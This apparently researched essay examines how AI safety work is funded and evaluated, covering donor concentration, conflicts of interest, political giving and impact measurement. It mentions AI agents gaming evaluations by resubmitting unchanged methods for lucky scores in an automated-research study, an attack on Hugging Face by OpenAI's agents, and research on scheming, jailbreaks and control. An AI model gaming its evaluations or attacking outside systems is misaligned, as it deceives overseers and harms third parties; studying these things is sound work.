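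A founder can be much harder to replace than an employee, because the organisation might not exist without them. But if the new organisation hires researchers from other safety groups, those groups lose the researchers' work. Coefficient Giving therefore advises would-be founders to talk to people already working on the problem, and is willing to fund a new team inside an existing organisation instead. It discourages people from founding an organisation if they aren't ready to spend considerable time on it over several years.

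Funding is uncertain at every stage. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every submission to Project Tailwind and may stop accepting them if too many arrive. A pre-seed grant comes with no promise of a seed grant, so a founder may have to lay off staff after a year. A nonprofit has no sales to show whether it is succeeding, which makes it harder to know when to give up and harder to persuade another funder to take over.

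Researchers who live on small grants take similar risks without an organisation to support them. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes applicants who send much the same information to five funders on slightly different forms, while outsiders can't tell whether a project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to continue for another quarter. An established source of small grants can close, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, and a funder can withdraw a grant it has already announced. A researcher who depends on grants needs savings or a second funder, because one rejected renewal can take away their whole income.

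## What happens when a few donors and AI companies pay for most of the work

A rejected renewal does the most damage when there are few other funders to ask. In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money that Manifund lists for the main AI safety funders. Its share is forecast to fall to 54% in 2026, because other donors' giving is growing faster.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the funders' shares:

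H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 if a single funder pays for everything and 0.1 if ten funders pay equal amounts. 1/H is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. On Manifund's figures, H was 0.54 in 2025 and should be about 0.33 in 2026, which is equivalent to going from 1.8 equal funders to about 3. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if H is above 0.18.

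The index treats each organisation as a separate funder, but some donors give through several. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants and offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding these amounts to Coefficient Giving's money raises its share to 56%. This combined source and the OpenAI Foundation are the two largest, and together they provide 69%.

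Many grantees depend on a single donor more than the field as a whole does. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in early 2025 that many organisations received about 80% of their budget from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants. If Good Ventures stopped funding them, the other 20% would pay for about ten weeks of work a year at their current spending.

### How one funder's opinion spreads

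A dominant funder can change what people work on without refusing anyone, because grantees try to guess what it would like. In 2024 Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone runs LessWrong, told Moskovitz that his decisions were having this chilling effect. Moskovitz replied that he hadn't intended it, but he accepted Habryka's account and offered to try to reduce the effect. One grantee's impression is limited evidence, even if the funder believes it. Better evidence is hard to find because records of rejected proposals don't include the ones people were afraid to write.

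When the largest funder turns down a project, other donors may also take the refusal as a judgment of the project's quality, because they know the funder has more staff and more private information than they do. But they often don't know why it said no, and the reason may have been a shortage of staff time.

Suppose three funders each have a 60% chance of supporting a good project. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If the two smaller funders copy the largest, that chance rises to 40%. But independent decisions also make harmful projects more likely to be funded. If each funder has a 10% chance of backing a harmful project by mistake, the chance that at least one will fund it is 27% if they decide independently and 10% if the smaller two copy the largest.

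Habryka also blamed Open Philanthropy for the lack of other funders. He said it had declined to pay for his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a similar platform, and had discouraged him from pursuing either. The complaint surprised the researcher Neel Nanda, because Jaan Tallinn was already paying for those grants and Open Philanthropy's money wouldn't have made him any more independent. Habryka answered that he had designed Lightspeed Grants to attract donors besides Tallinn.

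### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas within its existing programmes and, by default, would not take on new causes. The areas made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that it had expanded quickly and that its leaders didn't have the time and energy to engage with so many strategies. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

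Good Ventures' statement didn't name the areas, so people in the field pieced together a list. By Todd's account, it included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could have feelings, and organisations associated with the rationalist community around LessWrong, such as MIRI. Work on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates also lost support. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work in those areas, found another funder for its insect research until 2026, but not for all of its other work in those areas.

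The 5% measures the change for the funder. Suppose a small research area receives $5 million a year, and $4 million of that comes from a foundation that gives away $500 million a year. If the foundation stops funding the area, the area loses 80% of its money, while the foundation's budget changes by less than 1%.

Moskovitz discussed the decision at unusual length with critics on the EA Forum. Many of them thought he was protecting his reputation. He said this explanation was too narrow, because each controversial grant also used up his attention, energy and political influence, and he felt responsible for whatever his money paid for. He didn't want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He had been disappointed often enough that he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement by default.

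Some readers suggested that Moskovitz give a large endowment to an independent organisation, which could then fund unusual work without involving him. He had once proposed this, but his team persuaded him that people would blame him anyway. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported a controversial San Francisco district attorney. Many people in the city held it against him, though the grant was for unrelated work and he hadn't voted for the district attorney.

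Habryka thought the withdrawal worked like a blacklist of a whole community. He argued that the work losing support was the kind that had first attracted other donors, including Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, so cutting it could also reduce future funding. Moskovitz disagreed and said he would be happy to see others pay for work he no longer wanted to support. He had hoped that FTX would be the first of many new funders, and after it collapsed he worried again about being almost the only one.

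By October 2025 Good Ventures had reopened funding for research on AI systems' moral status and begun to consider right-of-centre AI policy groups case by case. A funder can quickly reverse a decision to stop funding an area, but researchers who have taken other jobs in the meantime may not come back.

Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving, called dependence on one funder a structural risk and apologised to the grantees who lost funding. The organisation was already planning to advise more donors, and the withdrawal led it to speed up those plans. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* describes "a surprising degree of early success" in working with other donors. New donors make grantees less dependent on Moskovitz's wealth and preferences. But if they all follow the same advisers' recommendations, grantees still depend on one group's judgement. Habryka therefore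 thought a new large donor should hire separate staff.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended its most disputed AI grant, $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit working mostly on advancing AI and later became a company. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other director, and visit about once a week.

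Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading organisations explicitly trying to build transformative AI. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also expected to learn about the field through a close relationship with OpenAI and to be better prepared for events it couldn't predict. It was comfortable with the size of the grant partly because OpenAI had other large sources of money.

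Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties. OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Readers could take these ties into account, but they couldn't tell from the disclosure whether Open Philanthropy would have made the same grant without them.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. That is consistent with the $7.5 million Open Philanthropy had given for AI risk by the previous autumn. Hoffman argued that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously approval from people known for worrying about AI.

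People have since disagreed about whether the money helped start a dangerous race. One participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an EA Forum discussion, had reread messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky. The participant thought it virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, and that it would probably have sought investors before 2019 or received larger pledges from its other donors. The participant also thought OpenAI hadn't sold the seat to close a deal, since its leadership had treated the offer as a friendly invitation.

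Another participant replied that research is a gamble, like drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing the breakthrough that attracts investors, $30 million gives someone with no other money a 26% chance of that breakthrough. It adds about 10 percentage points for someone who already has $100 million, and almost nothing for someone with $1 billion. OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so the grant made little difference if they would have paid when asked. The defender rejected the comparison because investors in AI research also pay for a convincing story and small signs of progress.

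Neither side could say much about what the board seat achieved. The defender said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admitted that a director's influence is hard to demonstrate. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021 and voted with three other directors to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Altman returned within days and Toner left the board. So a seat could give a safety-minded director a vote on who ran the company, but not enough power to make the decision last.

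Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review after three years, covering questions such as whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. It doesn't appear to have published the answers, and in 2026 people were still asking for a public account. This would be especially useful to donors who now want to influence AI companies from inside.

### Money from AI companies and their staff

Anthropic's seven founders alone have pledged far more money than the field currently receives, and many of the company's employees already know the field well. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined.

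Critics expect these donors to favour work that suits Anthropic. On the EA Forum, one argued that the donors would fund technical research done in or alongside AI companies and neglect campaigns to stop those companies. The donors might be sincere, because people who believe alignment is solvable, and that building advanced models helps to solve it, are more likely to join Anthropic. Researchers who hope for the donors' money might avoid criticising the company.

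Outside auditors have a more direct conflict. Anthropic's safety policy calls for independent reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic could still depend on donors who would lose money if the review went badly for the company.

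Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone doesn't prove this, since a funder may doubt that a campaign will work. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives", and Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Berger answered such suspicions by saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Transformer printed Elmore's accusation although Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so reporters who depend on a donor can still publish criticism of it.

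Some of the few rich people who take the danger seriously are Anthropic shareholders, so a rule against their money would exclude much of the field's funding. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. Yet Tallinn wants speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, and the fund he finances has backed MIRI, which wants to stop the race Anthropic is in. His example shows that a shareholder can fund work against the company's commercial interest. It is weaker evidence about employees, who also have colleagues and careers at the company.

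People have also asked Tallinn about his investment in Anthropic the same question they ask about the OpenAI grant. He thinks Anthropic would have raised the same amount without him and Moskovitz, perhaps on better terms, but he concedes that well-regarded investors may have helped it recruit its first staff.

The OpenAI Foundation is tied even more closely to one company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that some leaders of other charities question the foundation's governance and independence, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation team that makes its AI safety grants. If he funded a study that led regulators to restrict OpenAI, the foundation could lose far more on its shares than the study cost.

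When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for this kind of scrutiny will increasingly rise and fall with AI companies' share prices, and might shrink just when it is most needed. This problem would exist even if every donor were impartial.

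For now, the field's dependence on AI companies' wealth is mainly a forecast. Moskovitz made most of his fortune at Facebook, and the OpenAI Foundation accounts for only about 14% of the money Manifund expects in 2026. But if Anthropic's employees come to provide half the field's budget and their shares lose half their value, the field could lose a quarter of its income. Multi-year grants and cash reserves would reduce the disruption.

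### Safeguards and their gaps

Coefficient Giving and the Astralis Foundation guard against conflicts of interest in different ways. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures will by default give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares they receive in the AI and biosecurity companies they back. Neither organisation then stands to gain from the policy grants their staff recommend. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its funding.

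Coefficient Giving's rule covers how it handles new investments, while Astralis's rule covers whose money it accepts. Astralis's rule separates it more clearly from AI companies, but it also means turning away some of the donors most concerned about AI. The published rule doesn't mention people who own shares in AI companies but don't work for one.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* also requires everyone who investigates grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then require them to tell the other approvers about a conflict, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the decision. The policy discourages staff from sitting on grantees' boards, because a director owes loyalty to the grantee. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's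 board would go against that advice today, though the policy allows exceptions.

Grantees can protect themselves too. FAR.AI, which tests models for companies, sets out its rules in *We are committed to transparency*. It acknowledges funding in its papers and won't sign any agreement that could stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models. But it signs confidentiality agreements about unreleased models, so it often can't tell the public what it found in them.

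Companies can let someone else choose which projects to fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, and the British AI Security Institute organises the project's grants. The companies behind the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund first had an outside body, the Meridian Institute, administer it. After Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, the companies' own forum took over the fund.

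| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving donates its shares | The funder profiting from its policy grants | Shares its donors already own |
| Astralis refuses AI companies' and employees' money | Direct dependence on the industry | Donors who hold AI shares; the loss of willing donors |
| Staff disclose ties and withdraw | Favours to friends, family or former employers | Shared opinions across a small field |
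| FAR.AI keeps its right to comment | Silence about released models | Secrecy about unreleased ones |
| An outside body distributes company money | Companies picking their own critics | Companies ending their support |

None of these rules deals with a funder's honest mistakes. Only other funders who disagree, and have enough money to act on their views, can make up for those mistakes.

### Political giving

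American law bars private foundations such as Good Ventures from funding election campaigns and restricts their support for lobbying. Political work on AI therefore depends more than research does on companies and individuals.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safety rules, and later gave another $20 million. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that the group may use the money only for public education and policy work, not to help or oppose a candidate. Even with that restriction, the money may free the group's other funds for other purposes. The group also has links to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. These super PACs back candidates from both parties. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC, and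 several Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter.

The $40 million is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all causes in 2025. On the other side, technology executives and investors finance Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports lighter regulation and faster development. If Anthropic and its staff stopped giving, supporters of strict rules would have much less money to counter it.

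Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by outside auditors and giving the government power to block the release of dangerous models. Both could delay Anthropic's own products, which makes it harder to explain the donations as pure self-interest. But a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor can. Anthropic's other requests, such as tighter limits on chip exports and on copying American models, would handicap its Chinese rivals. A law can both reduce risk and help Anthropic, so legislators have to judge each proposal by what it would do.

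### Criticism of the field's culture

Some researchers think the problem goes beyond who pays. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors, 2024) examines four parts of the field: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It argues that these have produced a community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. A newcomer might learn about AI risk on a forum, then get careers advice and enter a competition, with advisers and judges who share the forum's assumptions. Members take those assumptions with them when they move into companies, universities and government.

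One donor, Coefficient Giving, helps pay for the careers advice at 80,000 Hours, the student groups that Kairos supports and BlueDot's courses. Since employers also rely on references from mentors they trust, a capable person outside these networks may find it harder to get into the field.

Ahmed and her co-authors describe how the community forms its beliefs, which doesn't show whether the beliefs are true. Climate scientists also train their successors and judge each other's work. A field becomes closed when its members ignore good objections, and the evidence that this happens in AI safety is mixed. People in the field criticise their funders in public, and the argument over Good Ventures drew more than 140 comments. But most of those critics already belonged to the community, and many shared its basic view of the danger.

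Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to lead a team on AI ethics at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the ideas that they think lead companies to try to build AGI. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they examine the history and writings of seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace some of the movements' ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to build it safely share a vision of utopia, and that both groups draw resources away from those whom AI already harms. They would prefer systems with a narrow purpose, which engineers can test properly.

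The early history of AI safety supports some of this account. The Singularity Institute began with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI, and several founders of today's AI companies came from the same circles as the people who warned about AI. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already objected to the TESCREAL label in 2023, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, arguing that it lumps together movements with different politics and ignores left-wing versions of the same ideas. The history of an idea is weak evidence about whether a particular system is dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent deep learning, came to fear extinction from AI after long careers outside these movements.

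Berger concedes that the name "effective altruism" has "a lot of baggage" but still defends the movement's goal. That may reassure donors who dislike the movement, but changing the name wouldn't answer criticism of how the field recruits people or chooses which problems to work on.

The press has focused mostly on influence in Washington. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that these fellows could turn legislators' attention from present harms to speculative ones, and towards licensing rules that would protect leading companies. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme didn't pursue particular policies or select applicants for their belief in long-term risks.

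Politico showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that they changed a law. Congress has few technical experts, so without outside money some offices would have had nobody to explain AI. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through a scientific association. Legislators who wanted advice from someone with no link to the industry or to its largest philanthropic critic would have had to pay for it from public funds.

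## How to tell whether the money reduced risk

Even a long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the money reduced risk. Suppose AI safety funding either lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% a year to 0.4% or had no effect. The chance of getting through twenty years safely is 92% if the funding worked and 90% if it didn't, so twenty safe years would raise the odds that it worked by only about 2%.

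Smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, happen often enough that they can be counted. But the count also rises when more people use AI and when companies look harder for incidents. Funders therefore rely on earlier signs: published papers, safety methods adopted by companies, changes in the law and people taking jobs in the field.

### Counting papers

The number of papers shows how much attention researchers pay to a subject. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Silva defines safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and counts papers on discrimination or privacy as ethics.

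The older, often-quoted figure that safety makes up 2% of all AI research comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, with data up to 2023. ETO defined safety very broadly but also counted articles far beyond the leading conferences. With another broad definition, *Brainrot* (2026) puts safety at about 12% of papers at leading conferences in 2025, up from 9% in 2022. Silva's share more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, so the definition affects the growth rate even more than the level. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the field has no widely accepted standard for what to include.

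The total also doesn't show what the papers are about. Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva found, 72% were on interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 papers were on scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or control, and just two of those were on control, the approach to using misaligned AI safely that Redwood Research pioneered. Researchers publish much of this work as preprints and reports, so a donor who judged Redwood by conference papers would miss most of what it does.

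Silva mainly criticizes safety papers for rarely addressing whom AI harms. None of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities in its abstract. Yet several papers in the ethics category found that filters for toxic language, and some alignment training, harm speakers of African American English. A donor who looked only at safety papers would miss these harms caused by safety methods.

Acceptance by a good conference is a noisy sign of quality. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. ETO found that safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, but a high citation count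 doesn't necessarily mean good research, because researchers also cite work that is fashionable or easy to build on.

Paper counts can't show what donors bought either. It would be a poor measure of cost per paper to divide the $570 million that the main funders gave in 2025 by Silva's 1,282 papers, which gives about $445,000. Donors also paid for training, policy work and unpublished research, while universities and companies paid for many of the papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that safety and reliability research, and especially its influence, is concentrated in a few AI companies.

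### The safetywashing study

A funder can instead use test scores to judge whether models have become safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), by a group led by the Center for AI Safety, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is, and showed that such scores can be misleading.

They first tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. From the results they extracted the first principal component, the single weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. If B is the table of standardised scores and PC₁ holds the weights, then

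capability score = B · PC₁

This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this number and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. They adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
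| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
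| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The benchmarks of general ability correlated with one another at an average of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with this figure, reasoning that one with a similarly high correlation with capability isn't measuring anything very distinct from it. The first four benchmarks in the table have correlations that high, and the researchers concluded that around half of safety benchmarks do too. A company could improve its scores on them by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. Meanwhile, the more capable models were more sycophantic and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

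They suspected that researchers also describe ordinary capability work as safety work to win grants. Funders encourage this when they pay for higher scores on the wrong benchmark.

One defence of these benchmarks is that a careful researcher compares a single model before and after applying a safety technique, so differences in model size don't matter. Ren and colleagues accepted this in principle but thought the rule would be too easy to ignore once a benchmark became popular. Another defence is that safety and capability may rise together on ordinary questions but not in rare, dangerous situations. Ren and colleagues replied that current benchmarks must then be missing those situations.

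The correlations also can't establish causation, because the companies that train the largest models may also do the most safety training. A property that improves with capability can still matter a great deal, but it is a weaker candidate for a donation, since companies will probably improve it anyway. The numbers are out of date, because they come from models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, which companies have long since surpassed. Anyone can repeat the calculation with newer models.

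### Changes in company and government practice

If a company adopts a method, someone outside the research field thought it was worth the cost. But it is hard to tell whether the company would have done the same without the funded research.

Frontier AI companies have written policies that state which dangerous capabilities would trigger extra precautions. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had some part in this. Its *Annual Report 2025* mentions a growing number of requests for expert input, including from companies writing such policies. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), three leading developers had applied enhanced safeguards by November 2025.

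The companies would very likely have written some policy without GovAI, since governments were pressing them to and they could copy one another. Silva notes that the policies mostly cover the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. GovAI's advice may have changed where a company set a threshold, or it may have changed nothing. Comparing drafts from before and after the advice would help settle this, but the companies keep their drafts private, and GovAI is reporting on its own work.

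The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a clearer case, because OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR. Without them, OpenAI could have hired a security firm or relied on its own staff. Redwood exists largely because of philanthropy, so donors can fairly claim some credit for the outside scrutiny, but not yet for making another attack less likely.

The best-known example in government is the Horizon Institute's fellows in Washington. AI companies were helping to pay for similar fellows in Congress, so legislators would have had some advice on AI anyway. Horizon's effect depends on how its fellows' advice differed from what the other fellows gave, and nobody has published a comparison. A new law would be more visible evidence of influence, but it might have passed without the fellows, and it may do little if no agency enforces it.

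Nobody seems to have tested what would have happened without the research in any of these cases. One inexpensive test would be to ask officials or company staff, before they see the funded research, to write down what they plan to do, then compare the plan with what they did. Job placements need a comparison too, as the outcome studies of training programmes show.

### Reviews of past grants

Funders publish far more about the grants they make than about the results. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, has listed the projects its AI Safety Fund supports, including software from Apollo Research to detect scheming by AI agents and a study of how much AI tools help people with cybersecurity tasks. These descriptions would be a good starting point for a review, since anyone could ask whether the software exists and who uses it.

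The Long-Term Future Fund was unusually open, but its records have gaps. The fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 covers 327 grants worth $12.16 million. Fifty-two grantees, who received a total of $1.41 million, asked the fund not to describe their grants publicly. They may have had good reasons, such as not wanting an employer to know about a planned career change, but outsiders can't check how those projects turned out.

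Two outsiders have tried to review the fund's grants. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, left out any grant he knew about from private conversations. He showed a more detailed version to some of the fund's managers but didn't publish it. He thought most unsuccessful grantees had taken reasonable risks, and that a negative public review could hurt them and might be wrong.

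In *Review of past grants*, another outsider looked up projects in the grants database of EA Funds, which included the Long-Term Future Fund. One was a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off, for which Lone Pine Games received a $100,000 grant in July 2022. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. The developer may have had a good explanation, but the fund could have explained what happened in a short public note.

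Sempere's concern for grantees is reasonable, and funders can address it by publishing totals instead of individual ratings. Totals would also help show whether hits-based giving works. If each grant has a 5% chance of a major success, a funder has an 8% chance of seeing none in 50 grants but only a 0.6% chance in 100. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund made well over 100 grants in 2025 alone. If it had defined success beforehand, it could learn within a few years whether its expected success rate was realistic, at least for results that appear that quickly.

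Large grants, such as the 2017 grant to OpenAI, also need individual reviews because a few of them account for so much of the money.

### Has the field made matters worse?

Reviews of single grants can miss harm that the field as a whole has done. Critics argue that people who feared superintelligence helped to create the race to build it. These people publicised the idea, and some helped to found, finance or staff OpenAI and Anthropic. A training programme may count graduates who join these companies as successes even though critics may see them as part of the harm.

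Critics also blame the field's research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped make models pleasant and useful enough to sell to the public. The safetywashing study is consistent with this complaint, since more capable models scored higher on tests of human preferences. But it compared finished models, so it can't show how much alignment research contributed to their abilities.

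The main reply is that companies would have built powerful AI anyway, because chips were improving and there was money to be made. On this view, the people who joined OpenAI and Anthropic changed who leads the race and how much the leaders care about safety, but had little effect on when it began. Nobody can test this directly. Donors should at least judge harm and success by the same standard. If OpenAI would have grown just as fast without its 2017 grant, companies might also have written their safety policies without GovAI.

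Even a small acceleration in AI progress can cancel the benefit of good safety research. Suppose a new technique would lower the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.8% if AI progress continued at the same speed, and each extra year of preparation would lower it by one percentage point. The technique does more harm than good if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than about ten weeks. A single technique will rarely speed up progress that much, but one that makes models much easier to sell might.

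### Automated safety research

In 2026, AI systems began to do some safety research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. The agents could train the model for about half an hour per attempt on one graphics processor, and they worked for up to 48 hours.

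The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. A method scored zero overall if the model failed to improve on just one benchmark, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test. An automatic check also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

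For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents did not eliminate the faults. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, they closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents because they could try about 150 methods and learn from the results, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest, and say researchers at leading companies might have done better.

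They list several other limits:

- The results apply only to faults that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure.
- They didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.
- The methods may have damaged abilities that nobody tested.
- New or rare faults have no benchmark for agents to work on.
- Agents that tried harder to cheat might escape detection. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

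The capability check also rejected only methods that made a model less capable. A method that made it more capable would have passed, so the study can't show that this kind of safety work avoids speeding up AI.

Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, much less clearly defined work. They took the research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. Agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the submissions then judged the agents' results as conference reviewers would, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

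The agents handled the engineering without help. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both dropped promising ideas after small, unconvincing tests. When automated reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing direction.

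The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But a second run of one project, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better. The same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, so the difference probably lies in the task. The agents did well when they could use a score to check whether they were improving, but did badly when they had to decide for themselves what was worth doing.

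### Computing power or salaries

Chen and colleagues estimate that running one agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid a researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, while one idea that took a researcher the full eight hours cost $1,200. These figures leave out the graphics processors and the time of the people who built the system and checked the benchmarks.

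A donor might conclude that safety grants should now go mostly to computing, but a simple calculation points the other way. Suppose AI can do a fraction f of a project's work, one agent hour replaces one human hour, and the rest still needs people. The cost, as a share of the original, is

(1 − f) + f × (4/150)

If AI can do 60% of the work, the project costs about 42% of what it used to, so a dollar buys 2.4 times as much research. Salaries still make up 96% of the new cost, and about 80% even if AI can do 90% of the work. Projects that need large experiments will spend a bigger share on computing, as some already do.

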